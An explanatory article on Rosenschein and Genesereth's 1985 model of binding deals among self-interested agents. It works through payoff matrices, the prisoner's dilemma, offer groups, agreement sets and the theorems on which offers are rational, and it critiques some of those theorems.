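# Deal-making among self-interested AI agents: offer groups, agreement sets and why negotiation can fail

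## Agents with different goals and the games they face

Deal-making among self-interested agents is a topic in multiagent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies several programs or robots acting in one environment. It draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each agent pursues its own payoff, but agents can still gain by committing to act jointly. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) presented an early formal model. In it, each agent announces which combined courses of action it would accept, and one that every agent accepts can become binding on all of them. Researchers have since put language-model agents into many of the same games, but the 1985 model applies to any agent with moves to choose from and payoffs to gain.

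### Agents that do not share a goal

In the early 1980s, researchers who studied systems of several agents called their field distributed artificial intelligence. Nearly all of them gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill ran empirical studies of cooperation strategies that asked, for example, what data distributed processors should share. Michael Georgeff built a formal model for merging independent agents' plans so that they would not conflict over a shared resource. The usual motive was efficiency, since a group that splits up a task should finish it sooner. Rosenschein and Genesereth called the common premise the benevolent agent assumption. Under this assumption, every agent helps the others, exchanges data and hypotheses freely, and carries out the tasks that others request.

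Assuming that agents are benevolent is sensible when one designer owns them all, but not when they answer to different people. Rosenschein and Genesereth's plainest example is an automated secretary that has to schedule a meeting with someone else's secretary, automated or human, while representing its owner's wishes. The two owners want different hours, but both want the meeting to happen. In a harsher case, autonomous land vehicles from two battalions, or from two NATO allies, may meet in a combat zone with different missions. Even enemy vehicles may both do better by avoiding combat for a while. In each case the agents' goals conflict only in part, which leaves room for a compromise that a theory of benevolent agents cannot describe.

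By contrast, the robots in Rosenschein and Genesereth's third example share the goal of building a space station. But fuel runs low and objects drift, and robots with different tasks then get in each other's way. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest that these robots might also settle their small conflicts by negotiation, so the general framework would be useful even where agents are benevolent. They suggest this as an engineering convenience and do not test it.

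Rosenschein's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Interaction* (1986), had as a central aim to do without shared goals. In the abstract of a 2013 talk, *Multiagent Systems, and the Search for Appropriate Foundations*, he counted the turn to self-motivated agents among the field's disruptions. He claims in *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University* that the 1985 paper was the first in artificial intelligence to analyse interactions between agents using game theory.

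### Reading a payoff matrix

Rosenschein and Genesereth borrowed the payoff matrix from game theory. Here is their first example, for two agents with two moves each. One agent picks a row, and at the same time the other picks a column.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3/1 | 2/2 |
| **Row plays b** | 2/5 | 0/1 |

A joint move consists of one move for every agent. In the joint move b|a, the row agent plays b and the column agent plays a. The cell for b|a holds 2/5, so the row agent gets 2 and the column agent gets 5. These numbers are utilities, the value each agent places on the whole outcome, which for a charitable agent can include the good of others. "Self-interested" therefore means only that each agent tries to increase its own utility, and "rational" means that it picks whatever does so best in this single encounter, ignoring reputation and later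 meetings.

If the column agent plays a, the row agent gets 3 from a and 2 from b. If the column agent plays b, the row agent gets 2 from a and 0 from b. Move a is better for the row agent in both cases, so a strictly dominates b. If the 3 were a 2, the moves would tie in the first case and a would still be better in the second. Move a would then only weakly dominate b, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better.

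The column agent has no dominant move. Its best reply to a is b (2 against 1), and its best reply to b is a (5 against 1). If it knows the row agent's payoffs and knows that the row agent is rational, it can predict a and choose b. The result is a|b, with payoffs 2/2. This joint move is the only Nash equilibrium in the matrix, meaning that it is the only one where neither agent can gain by changing its own move alone. If every agent has a dominant move, those moves together form a Nash equilibrium. *Dominant Strategies*, from the game theory course by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, adds that an equilibrium in strictly dominant moves must be unique.

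Moving from a|b to b|a leaves the row agent's payoff at 2 and raises the column agent's from 2 to 5. A change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement, and an outcome that allows no such change is Pareto optimal. This test compares each agent's payoffs only with that same agent's other payoffs, so it doesn't require a common unit. Comparing the total payoffs, 4 for a|b and 7 for b|a, does require one. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Pareto Optimality*, liken comparing totals to looking for the outcome with the highest revenue without knowing the currency of each agent's payoff.

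In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. Moving from a|b to b|a requires both agents to change, so a|b can remain an equilibrium even though b|a is a Pareto improvement.

Games that involve chance also require the expected payoff, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the column agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action, the row agent expects 2.5 from a (half of 3 plus half of 2) and 1 from b. Expected payoffs depend on the size of the payoffs, not just their order.

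### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known case of an equilibrium that every agent would like to leave is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. The story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. The moves are c for cooperate (stay silent, in the story) and d for defect (confess), and with the 1985 payoffs the matrix is this:

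| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays c** | 3/3 | 0/5 |
| **Row plays d** | 5/0 | 1/1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection strictly dominates for the row agent, and the same reasoning holds for the column agent. Both therefore defect (d|d) and get 1 each, although both prefer c|c, where they would get 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that each agent needs to know only its own payoffs, and does not have to know the other's payoffs or believe the other is rational. This makes the dilemma harder to escape than the first matrix, where the column agent had to predict the row agent's choice before making its own.

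The same entry gives another version that is closer to deal-making. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each may keep the cap or hand it over. If an agent's own cap is worth 1 to it and the other's cap is worth 3, a swap gives 3/3 and two refusals give 1/1. An agent that keeps its cap and receives the other's gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The payoffs are ordered as in the table. Any exchange in which each side can take the other's goods and withhold its own has this structure.

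With the 1985 numbers, mutual cooperation (c|c) is the best that both agents can have at once. It gives each agent 3, while a coin toss between c|d and d|c would give each an expected payoff of 2.5. This result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the order would be unchanged, but the coin toss would be worth 3.5 to each agent, which is better than mutual cooperation.

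Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not defect in all hundred rounds, but this is weak evidence against the argument. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, answered that behaviour in a long series is weak evidence of what is rational in a single round. He was right to separate the two, because in a series an agent can punish a defection in a later round. Binding deals have to solve the dilemma in a single encounter, where later punishment is impossible.

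### What agents can work out without communicating

Before they turned to deals, Genesereth and Rosenschein studied with their colleague Matt Ginsberg how well agents can do without communicating. Their 1984 reports start from the rule that a move is irrational if every payoff it might bring, given what the other agents might do, is lower than every payoff that some other move might bring. Which payoffs are possible depends on what the agent assumes about the others, and as Rosenschein and Genesereth recount, stronger assumptions eliminate more moves.

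The weakest assumption an agent can make about the others is that they may do anything. Their moves may be random, or even malevolent and dependent on the agent's own. Even then, the agent can work out its best move in some games. In a matrix where the row agent gets 1 or 0 from move a and 3 or 2 from move b, the worst result of b beats the best result of a, so the row agent should play b whoever the opponent is. This comparison doesn't identify a best move in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection brings 5 or 1 and cooperation brings 3 or 0, because the worst result of defection is lower than the best result of cooperation.

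To conclude that it should defect, an agent must also assume that the other agent's move is fixed, regardless of its own. It can then compare payoffs one column at a time, which is the dominance argument (the 1984 work calls it case analysis). If it also assumes that the others are rational, it can first rule out the moves they would never make and then reason about the rest, as the column agent did in the first matrix.

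Even together, these assumptions fail on a game that looks trivial. Suppose both agents receive 7 at a|a, 4 at a|b, 5 at b|a and 6 at b|b. Both do best at a|a, yet no move dominates, because an agent that expects b should answer with b. The game has two equilibria, and the assumptions so far do not exclude the worse one, b|b. The 1984 work selects a|a by adding an assumption called informed rationality, under which each agent supposes that the others will respond rationally to whatever move it makes. Playing a would then bring the reply a and a payoff of 7, while playing b would bring the reply b and a payoff of 6. The assumption is somewhat strange, since the agents move simultaneously and cannot see the moves they are supposed to be responding to.

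Game theorists had often stipulated the answer. In their catalogue of two-by-two games, Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer appealed to common sense and assumed that players choose the single Pareto equilibrium where one exists. Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that anyone building an agent needs to know which assumptions its choice rests on. They also remarked that common knowledge of rationality would single out a|a too, but this is doubtful, at least on the ordinary meaning of rationality. An agent that expects the other to play b makes no mistake by playing b itself, and the other makes no mistake by expecting it to do so.

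The prisoner's dilemma required still more assumptions. *Cooperation Without Communication* (Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, 1986), a conference paper presenting part of the 1984 work, extended the notion of rationality from individual actions to decision procedures. Two agents that run the same procedure in a symmetric game will make the same move, so only c|c and d|d can happen. A procedure that outputs c earns 3, while one that outputs d earns 1. The argument depends entirely on this premise, because an agent that seriously doubts its opponent runs the same procedure will go back to comparing columns and defect.

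The three researchers wanted to prove a general result: a group of rational agents will not make a joint move that is worse for everybody than another. They could not prove it, because some games have two best plans. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the space station's robots must each take one of two jobs, a or b, and that both get 2 if they take different jobs and 0 if they take the same one. The joint moves a|b and b|a are equally good, and both are equilibria. The robots have no conflict of interest, but they have no way to choose between the two moves. Because they run the same procedure, which is what helped the prisoners, any reasoning that leads the first robot to take job a leads the second to take it too. Randomising helps only a little. If each robot independently takes job a with probability *p*, they split the jobs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than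 one half, so the expected payoff never exceeds 1.

Agents may sometimes settle on the same plan because a feature of the situation makes it stand out. Thomas Schelling called such a plan a focal point, and Rosenschein later explored the idea with Sarit Kraus and others as a way for automated agents to coordinate without communicating. If nothing distinguishes the two plans, the agents have to communicate.

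### What communication and binding promises add

The two robots need to communicate very little. Rosenschein and Genesereth observe that the agents only have to identify themselves and follow a common rule, such as that the agent with the lowest name performs the lowest-ordered action. The first robot then takes job a and the second takes job b. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because a robot that broke it would only hurt itself.

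Talk of this kind does not help the prisoners. Even if they identify themselves and agree on c|c, each still gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if its partner keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner breaks it. They need a binding promise, one that an agent cannot break once it has been accepted. If a promise of c|c takes effect only when both agents make it, an agent that offers c|c either gets c|c or remains free to make whatever move it would have made anyway. The offer therefore cannot leave it cooperating alone for a payoff of 0.

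In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, agents communicate by declaring the joint moves they would accept. When their declarations overlap, the agents are "compelled", in the paper's word, to carry out their parts. The model does not specify who or what compels them.

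## Offer groups and how they combine into a deal

Rosenschein and Genesereth's procedure has a single exchange, in which all agents simultaneously submit an offer group and a backup move. An agent's offer group is the set of joint moves it would accept as binding, and its backup move is what it will do if there is no deal. The agreement set contains the joint moves that appear in every agent's offer group. If it has one member, that joint move is the deal. If it has several, a fair arbiter picks one and tells every agent. All the agents must then carry out their parts of the deal. If the agreement set is empty, each agent makes its backup move, and what it gets from the resulting joint move is its no-deal payoff.

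"Fair" here means only that each of the n members of the agreement set has the same chance of being picked. Rosenschein and Genesereth picture the arbiter tossing an n-sided coin. The arbiter doesn't look at the payoffs, so it may pick a joint move that is worse for everybody than another one in the set. But it can settle a tie. The two space-station robots, for example, could both offer both splits of their jobs and let the arbiter decide.

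### What an offer can bring

The payoff function p(*i*, *x*) gives what agent *i* gets from the joint move *x*. An offer group *O* is any set of joint moves. With two agents, the agreement set is the intersection of their offer groups, *O*₁ ∩ *O*₂.

Before it submits anything, an agent has to ask what a backup move *m* and an offer group *O* might bring together. The function pay(*i*, *m*, *O*) answers with a set of possible payoffs, and it has two cases:

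- If at least one joint move in *O* might also be on offer from all the other agents, pay(*i*, *m*, *O*) contains p(*i*, *d*) for every such joint move *d*.
- Otherwise, pay(*i*, *m*, *O*) contains p(*i*, *x*) for every joint move *x* that combines *m* with moves the other agents might make.

What the others might offer or do depends on how rational the agent thinks they are. The offer group affects the result only when a deal is possible, and the backup move *m* affects it only when no deal is possible.

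In the first matrix, the row and column agents get 3/1 from a|a, 2/2 from a|b, 2/5 from b|a and 0/1 from b|b. Suppose the row agent expects the column agent to offer only b|a. If the row agent offers only a|a, with a as its backup move, there can be no deal. It will get 3 or 2, depending on the column agent's backup move, so its payoff set is {3, 2}. If it adds b|a to its offer, its payoff set becomes {2}, whatever its backup move is.

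The definition has a gap because a single possible match puts an agent in the first case, and the set then leaves out the agent's payoff if the match fails. Suppose the row agent offers b|a, has b as its backup move, and thinks the column agent will offer either b|a or nothing. The function returns {2}, although the row agent would get 0 if the column agent offered nothing and played b. The function is complete if the agent expects one specific offer group from the others, or if every group it considers possible overlaps with its own. Most of the theorems in the technical report assume one fixed group, so the gap doesn't affect them.

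Rosenschein and Genesereth also assume that an agent's offer doesn't affect the moves it expects from others, and that its backup move doesn't affect the offers it expects. This makes sense if all agents reveal their offers and backup moves at the same time. As future work, they suggest a version in which agents make their offers first and choose their moves afterwards. An agent could then learn from a rejected offer before it moved.

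### A minimum payoff fixes the whole group

Four joint moves can form 16 sets, counting the empty one. Rosenschein and Genesereth reduce this number with a condition they call monotonic satisfaction, under which an agent satisfied with a payoff is also satisfied with any equal or higher payoff. In symbols, if *r* is in agent *i*'s offer group and p(*i*, *r*) ≤ p(*i*, *s*), then *s* is in the group too. An agent therefore only has to choose a minimum payoff, and its offer group consists of every joint move that gives it at least that payoff.

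In the matrix above, the row agent can choose among three groups, apart from offering nothing:

- With a minimum of 3, it offers {a|a}.
- With a minimum of 2, it offers {a|a, a|b, b|a}.
- With a minimum of 0, it offers all four joint moves.

The column agent also has three:

- With a minimum of 5, it offers {b|a}.
- With a minimum of 2, it offers {b|a, a|b}.
- With a minimum of 1, it offers all four, because a|a and b|b both pay it 1.

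The condition saves more work as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with two moves each have 1,024 joint moves and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of joint moves, but each agent has to consider at most 1,025 groups.

Some offers that might look natural are ruled out. For example, the row agent can't accept a|b and refuse b|a, since both pay it 2. The payoffs are supposed to express everything the agent cares about, so if it envied the column agent's 5 in b|a, its own payoff for b|a would already be lower.

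Rosenschein and Genesereth treat monotonic satisfaction as part of the meaning of "utility". This seems too strong when the arbiter chooses at random, because an agent can be satisfied with a joint move and still do better by leaving it out of its offer. Suppose an agent has three joint moves worth 10, 3 and 2 to it, and backup moves worth 0. The other agent will accept only the joint move worth 2 with probability 4/5, and all three with probability 1/5. Offering all three is worth 2.6 to the agent on average, more than any other group that meets the condition. But offering the 10 and the 2 without the 3 is worth 2.8. Including the 3 makes a difference only when the other agent would accept all three, and in that case it lowers the average from 6 to 5.

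If the agent knows the other's offer group, it never needs such an offer. It can find the highest payoff it can get from any joint move in that group and set its own minimum there. The agreement set will then contain nothing that gives it a lower payoff. If that payoff is worse than no deal, the agent can set a higher minimum and refuse. Monotonic satisfaction can therefore lower the agent's payoff only when the agent is uncertain about the other's offer group.

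A similar result holds for a closely related procedure in voting theory. Núñez and Laslier (2015), in *Bargaining through Approval*, studied two players who each announce the set of options they approve. A player is "sincere" if it approves every option it likes better than one it has approved, which is the same condition as monotonic satisfaction. They found that each player always has a sincere best reply to a fixed set of approvals, but may not have one when the other player randomises.

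### Intersecting the groups

Suppose the row agent submits {a|a} and the column agent submits {b|a}. Each has offered only its favourite joint move, so the intersection of their offer groups is empty and each agent plays its backup move. If the backup moves are the ones they would choose without communication, the row agent plays a and the column agent plays b, for a payoff of 2/2.

If the row agent lowers its minimum to 2, its group becomes {a|a, a|b, b|a}. The intersection with {b|a} is {b|a}, so the agents don't need an arbiter, and the payoffs are 2/5. The row agent gets 2 with or without this deal, so it gains nothing from its wider offer, while the column agent gains 3.

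If the column agent also lowers its minimum, to 2, it submits {b|a, a|b}. The agreement set is then {a|b, b|a}. The row agent gets 2 from either deal, while the column agent gets 2 or 5. In the basic model, the column agent can't tell whether the set {2, 5} is better or worse than a certain 3. If an arbiter chooses between the deals by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoffs are 2 for the row agent and 3.5 for the column agent.

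The table gives the expected payoffs for all nine combinations of minimum payoffs.

| | Column's minimum is 5 | Column's minimum is 2 | Column's minimum is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's minimum is 3** | no deal | no deal | 3/1 |
| **Row's minimum is 2** | 2/5 | 2/3.5 | 2.33/2.67 |
| **Row's minimum is 0** | 2/5 | 2/3.5 | 1.75/2.25 |

Accepting more does not always help an agent. If the row agent's minimum is 3, the column agent can get a deal only by accepting everything. It then gets 1 from a|a, less than the 2 it would have got from the backup moves. If the row agent's minimum is 2, the column agent loses 1.5 by lowering its own minimum from 5 to 2. If both accept everything, the arbiter will pick b|b one time in four, although a|b is better for both. The procedure finds the joint moves that everyone has offered, and how good these are depends on which groups it is rational to submit.

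Agents can avoid their backup moves even when the agreement set is empty. In Núñez and Laslier's procedure, the option with the most approvals wins, and a uniform lottery breaks ties. If the two agents' sets overlap, the lottery runs over the overlap, as with a fair arbiter. If they don't, every approved option has one approval, and the lottery runs over all of them. For {a|a} and {b|a}, a coin toss would decide between the two favourites, with expected payoffs of 2.5/3. Both agents would prefer that to the 2/2 from their backup moves.

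Núñez and Laslier prove that each player in equilibrium expects at least the average of its payoffs over all the options, because it could always approve exactly the options the other player doesn't, so that everything ties. The column agent's average in this matrix is 2.25, slightly more than the 2 it gets with no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth briefly mention a similar idea, building deals from the union of the offers instead of their intersection, and leave it for later work. However, such a rule can bind an agent to a joint move that it never offered and that gives it a lower payoff than its backup move would have. Under the intersection rule, an agent never has to carry out a joint move as a deal if it left that move out of its offer group.

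Language-model agents can also approve sets of options. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents mark which proposed contracts or mediators they approve, and approval voting selects one.

### More than two agents

With *n* agents, the agreement set is *O*₁ ∩ *O*₂ ∩ … ∩ *O*ₙ. A joint move needs everyone's acceptance, so any agent can veto it by leaving it out of its offer group, and an agent that offers nothing vetoes every deal. For example, if three automated secretaries are trying to schedule a meeting, and two of them each offer both ten o'clock and eleven o'clock while the third offers only three o'clock, the agreement set is empty. The first two get no deal either, even if they would be willing to meet without the third.

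Adding an agent can only shrink the agreement set or leave it unchanged. If ten agents each accept a joint move with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the chance that all ten accept it is only about 35%. Real preferences are rarely independent, and the chance will be higher if the agents have similar interests and lower if their interests are opposed.

Kalai and Samet (1985), in *Unanimity Games and Pareto Optimality*, analysed a stricter version of the same rule. Each player names a single outcome, which becomes binding only if all players name the same one. Otherwise the status quo remains, which can mean playing the underlying game without the procedure. With only one attempt, every outcome that all players prefer to the status quo is an equilibrium, because a player who named anything else would get the status quo instead. But some equilibria end without agreement. If three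 players name three different outcomes, none of them can bring about an agreement by changing only its own choice.

Offer groups have the same weakness. If two of three agents offer nothing, the third agent's offer makes no difference, so offering nothing is a best reply for each of them. Still, a set of outcomes is easier to match than a single one. If the row and column agents in the matrix could each name only their favourite joint move, they would never reach a deal. If the row agent can list three joint moves, they reach a deal as soon as the column agent offers b|a.

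### Offers that bind only some agents

The two secretaries who agree would not need the third if they were allowed to make a deal between themselves. Rosenschein and Genesereth sketch an extension that permits this. A partial offer names moves for only some of the agents. It must include a move for the agent that makes it, and if it names no one else, it amounts to a one-sided commitment. If all the agents it names accept it, they have to carry it out. If they accept several such offers, an arbiter again selects one.

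Partial offers can lead an agent to promise more than it can do. Suppose a space-station robot offers to hold a beam for one colleague and to fetch fuel for another at the same time. If both accept, it can't keep both promises. This can't happen with full offers, because both colleagues would have to accept each joint move, including the robot's part in it, and the arbiter would choose only one. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore ban contradictory promises, which are partial offers that an agent couldn't carry out together if others accepted both.

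The ban keeps promises credible, but the robot now has to guess which colleague will accept. If it guesses wrong, it gets no deal even though the other colleague was willing. *The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001) describes a practical version of this problem in the contract net protocol, a widely used method for assigning tasks among agents. An agent that takes part in many negotiations at once can reserve its resources early, but this has the same drawback as the ban, since the agent may turn other work away and then lose the bid. If it reserves them late, it may commit to more tasks than it can do. Schillo and colleagues compare several strategies and conclude that none is best in every setting.

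Rosenschein and Genesereth also leave open what an agent gets when others make a deal without it. They say the excluded agent might have to make its backup move anyway, which may clash badly with the deal. Or it might be free to change its move once it knows what the others have agreed, but then the backup moves would no longer be fixed in advance and the pay function would need a new definition.

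They also suggest avoiding it by treating a partial offer as an offer of every joint move that contains it. The earlier analysis then applies unchanged, but partial offers lose much of their purpose, because every agent must again accept the deal and the third secretary can veto it. Monotonic satisfaction can also distort the offer. If the row agent in the matrix offers to play a, this counts as offering a|a and a|b. Since a|b gives it a payoff of 2, it must also offer b|a, which gives it the same payoff, so it may have to play b when it wanted to promise a.

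Another extension lets agents offer combinations of joint moves that others must match as a whole. This matters in games where each agent has an incentive to offer only the joint move it prefers most.

### What the model takes for granted

The procedure assumes that the agents know the payoffs, that they submit everything in one simultaneous round, that the arbiter is fair, and that enforcement is certain.

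An agent can form its offer group from its own payoffs alone, and the arbiter needs only the groups. But knowing the other agents' payoffs helps an agent choose a sensible minimum, because it has to predict what they will offer. For example, the row agent can expect b|a in the column agent's group only if it knows that b|a is the column agent's favourite joint move.

The later journal version, *Single-phase agreements among rational agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1993), calls the mechanism "one-phase". Agents cannot make a counteroffer or a concession. If the row agent offers {a|a} and the other agent offers {b|a}, the attempt ends without a deal, even though the row agent would have lost nothing by accepting b|a.

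It is harder to assume a fair arbiter when an agent could gain by corrupting it. In the example with two members in the agreement set, the column agent gets 5 from b|a and 2 from a|b, so it would benefit from an arbiter biased toward b|a. The row agent gets 2 either way and has no reason to check. If the payoffs were such that a biased draw helped one agent at the other's expense, both would need a way to verify that the draw was fair.

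Enforcement must still hold after the arbiter announces its choice, when each agent knows exactly what it must do. Since a|b is the only Nash equilibrium in this matrix, any other deal would then give at least one agent a reason to cheat. For example, if the deal is b|a, the row agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by playing a instead.

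## Which offers a rational agent makes

An agent making an offer has to choose a minimum payoff. This is hard because it usually doesn't know what the others are about to submit. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore define when an offer group is irrational, instead of looking for a single best offer. They then use assumptions about the other agents to prove that an agent can include some joint moves and leave out others.

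### When an offer group is irrational

The definition compares sets of possible payoffs. One set dominates another if every payoff in the first is at least as high as every payoff in the second, and at least one payoff in the first is strictly higher than one in the second. For example, {3} dominates {2, 3}, but neither {3} nor {2, 5} dominates the other.

An offer group is irrational if, for some backup move, every payoff it might bring is lower than every payoff that another group might bring. Here is the first matrix again:

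| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3/1 | 2/2 |
| **Row plays b** | 2/5 | 0/1 |

Suppose the column agent expects the row agent to offer only a|a, and to play a if there is no deal. The column agent then gets 1 if it offers all four joint moves, but 2 if it offers only b|a with b as its backup move, so offering all four is irrational.

The phrase "some backup move" in the definition is a problem if it includes moves that the agent would never make. Suppose the column agent offers b|a and has b as its backup move. If the row agent's backup move is a, it gets 2 whether it offers {a|a} or {a|a, a|b, b|a}, so neither group makes the other irrational. If its backup move is b, it gets 0 from {a|a} and 2 from the wider group. Read literally, the definition would then make {a|a} irrational because of a backup move that the row agent has no reason to choose. This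 would contradict Theorem 2 below, so it makes more sense to compare offer groups only for rational backup moves.

### Four assumptions about the other agents' offers

What a group might bring depends on what the other agents might submit. Rosenschein and Genesereth define four assumptions that an agent can make about this:

- **Minimal deal rationality:** The others may offer anything, and their offers may depend on the agent's own.
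- **Separate deal rationality:** The others offer only groups that are rational for them.
- **Unique deal rationality:** The others have fixed their offers in advance, so the agent's own offer cannot affect them. The agent doesn't have to know what they are, and they don't have to be rational.
- **Individual deal rationality:** The others have fixed their offers in advance, and these offers are rational.

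In the matrix above, a row agent that assumes only minimal deal rationality has to allow for all 16 sets the column agent could submit, including strange ones such as {b|b}. Unique deal rationality still allows all 16, but the row agent can consider each one separately, as the dominance argument compares payoffs one column at a time. Individual deal rationality also lets the row agent rule out {b|b}, because that set leaves out the column agent's favourite joint move.

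### Why an agent can always offer its best joint move

Theorem 1 is that every agent has a nonempty rational offer group. Suppose an agent plans to offer nothing and rely on its backup move, but then adds an offer of the joint move that gives it the highest payoff. If all the others have offered this joint move too, it becomes the deal and the agent gets that payoff. If they haven't, each agent makes the same backup move as before. Adding the offer can therefore raise the agent's payoff but cannot lower it.

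Because of monotonic satisfaction, any nonempty offer group includes the agent's best joint move, so offering that move is always rational. The argument holds even under minimal deal rationality, because it doesn't depend on why the others accept or refuse.

It matters that offers have no effect on backup moves. Suppose the column agent could see that the row agent had offered only a|a, and responded by changing its backup move from a to b. The row agent would get 2 instead of 3, and would have done better to offer nothing.

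The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent should offer only its best joint move. Suppose an automated secretary prefers meeting at ten o'clock to meeting at eleven, and prefers eleven to no meeting. If the other secretary offers only eleven, the first can safely offer ten, but it must also offer eleven to get a meeting.

### Why an agent can leave out what is no better than no deal

Theorem 2 gives a lower limit for offers. Under unique deal rationality, if a joint move gives an agent a payoff no higher than the lowest it might get without a deal, the agent has a rational offer group that leaves this joint move out. The only exception is the agent's best joint move, which stays in the group by Theorem 1.

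Suppose the joint move *d* gives the agent a payoff no higher than no deal would. The agent then loses nothing by setting its minimum just above that payoff, whatever offers the others have fixed, so it doesn't need to know them. If the others haven't all offered *d*, it makes no difference whether the agent offers it. If they have all offered *d* and also something in the agent's group that is better for the agent, leaving *d* out prevents the arbiter from picking *d*. If they have all offered *d* but nothing better for the agent, leaving it out results in no deal, which is at least as good.

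How much an agent can leave out of its offer depends on what it knows about the others' backup moves. Suppose the column agent in the matrix above has b as its backup move. Without a deal, it gets 2 if the row agent plays a and 1 if the row agent plays b. If it can't predict the row agent's move, it can leave out only a|a and b|b, which each pay it 1. If it knows that the row agent will play a, it can also leave out a|b, which pays it 2, and offer just {b|a}.

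In some games, an agent can apply the theorem without knowing anything about the others' moves. Rosenschein and Genesereth give this example:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1/4 | 0/5 |
| **Row plays b** | 3/2 | 2/7 |

The row agent should choose b as its backup move against any opponent, which guarantees it at least 2 without a deal. By Theorem 2, it can leave a|a, a|b and b|b out of its offer, so {b|a} is a rational offer. Rosenschein and Genesereth add that {b|a, b|b} may also be rational, depending on what the column agent offers. If the column agent doesn't offer b|b, both groups lead to the same result. If it offers both b|a and b|b, the larger group is worse for the row agent because the arbiter may pick b|b.

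For the column agent, b strictly dominates a, and b|b is the best joint move, so that agent can offer only {b|b}. The two offers don't overlap, but the backup moves produce b|b anyway, so neither agent loses anything by failing to make a deal.

### The perverse opponent

Theorem 2 fails under minimal deal rationality. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagine a perverse opponent who accepts the agent's best joint move if the agent's offer also includes a low-payoff one, and otherwise accepts nothing.

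Suppose a column agent like this has b as its backup move in the first matrix. A row agent that offers all four joint moves, including b|b with its payoff of 0, gets the deal a|a and a payoff of 3. If it leaves out b|b, there is no deal and it gets 2. The row agent therefore gains by offering b|b, even though b|b never becomes the deal.

An opponent that submits its offer at the same time as the agent can't see the agent's offer first, but it might be able to predict the offer or read the program that produces it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs can renegotiate. They work out the outcome of their default choices and, if it is inefficient, replace it with a Pareto improvement that both programs specify.

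To prove that players will want to use such programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. This means that if two programs fail to renegotiate, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's default program. The assumption has much the same effect as unique deal rationality, since both exclude an opponent whose response depends on offers that don't lead to agreement.

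### Why an agent might leave out what is worse for everyone

Under individual deal rationality, if every agent gets less from the joint move *d* than from the joint move *c*, every agent has a rational offer group that leaves out *d* (Theorem 5). This is the offer version of the general result that the 1984 work could not prove for agents without communication.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the others' offer includes *d*. By monotonic satisfaction, it must also include *c*, which they all prefer to *d*. The agent can then set its minimum just above its payoff from *d*. Since *c* is available, the agents will still reach a deal, and it will give this agent a higher payoff than *d*.

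In the second case, the others' offer doesn't include *d*, so *d* can't become the deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth conclude from this that the agent again loses nothing by setting its minimum above *d*. This doesn't follow, because a higher minimum also removes every joint move that pays the agent less than *d*, and the others may have offered one of those.

In an example (not from the technical report) of the problem, two secretaries can meet at ten, eleven or three o'clock. If they make no deal, neither books anything.

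| | First secretary | Second secretary |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten o'clock** | 3 | 2 |
| **Eleven o'clock** | 2 | 1 |
| **Three o'clock** | 1 | 3 |
| **No meeting** | 0 | 0 |

Both secretaries prefer ten o'clock to eleven. Suppose the second secretary offers only three o'clock, its favourite. The first secretary then has to offer three o'clock to get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. By monotonic satisfaction, it must also offer eleven, which gives it a higher payoff than three o'clock. So it has no rational offer group without eleven, and Theorem 5 is false as stated. Rosenschein and Genesereth also advise agents to leave out everything that gives them a lower payoff than a joint move that is worse for everyone. Here the first secretary would have to leave out three o'clock, and it would get no meeting.

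A weaker version of the theorem holds, in which an agent that knows the others' offer can always keep a joint move that is worse for everyone out of the agreement set. For example, if the second secretary offered eleven o'clock, it would also have to offer ten, and the first secretary could then offer only ten.

An agent that doesn't know the other's offer may have to take that risk. Suppose the first secretary thinks the second will offer either three o'clock alone or all three hours. If the first offers only ten o'clock, it gets 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. If it offers all three hours, it gets 1 in the first case and 2 on average in the second. Offering all three is better if the first case is more likely than the second. If the second secretary also offers all three, the arbiter will pick eleven o'clock one time in three.

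### Games in which the agents share a best joint move

The problem with Theorem 5 doesn't arise if all the agents have the same favourite. One of Rosenschein and Genesereth's examples is the game with a single best plan, where both agents receive the payoff shown:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 7 | 4 |
| **Row plays b** | 5 | 6 |

Without communication, agents needed the odd assumption of informed rationality to settle on a|a. When they can make offers, most of the argument for a|a comes from Theorem 1. Each agent can offer a|a, and any nonempty offer must include it, so a|a is in the agreement set as long as both agents offer something.

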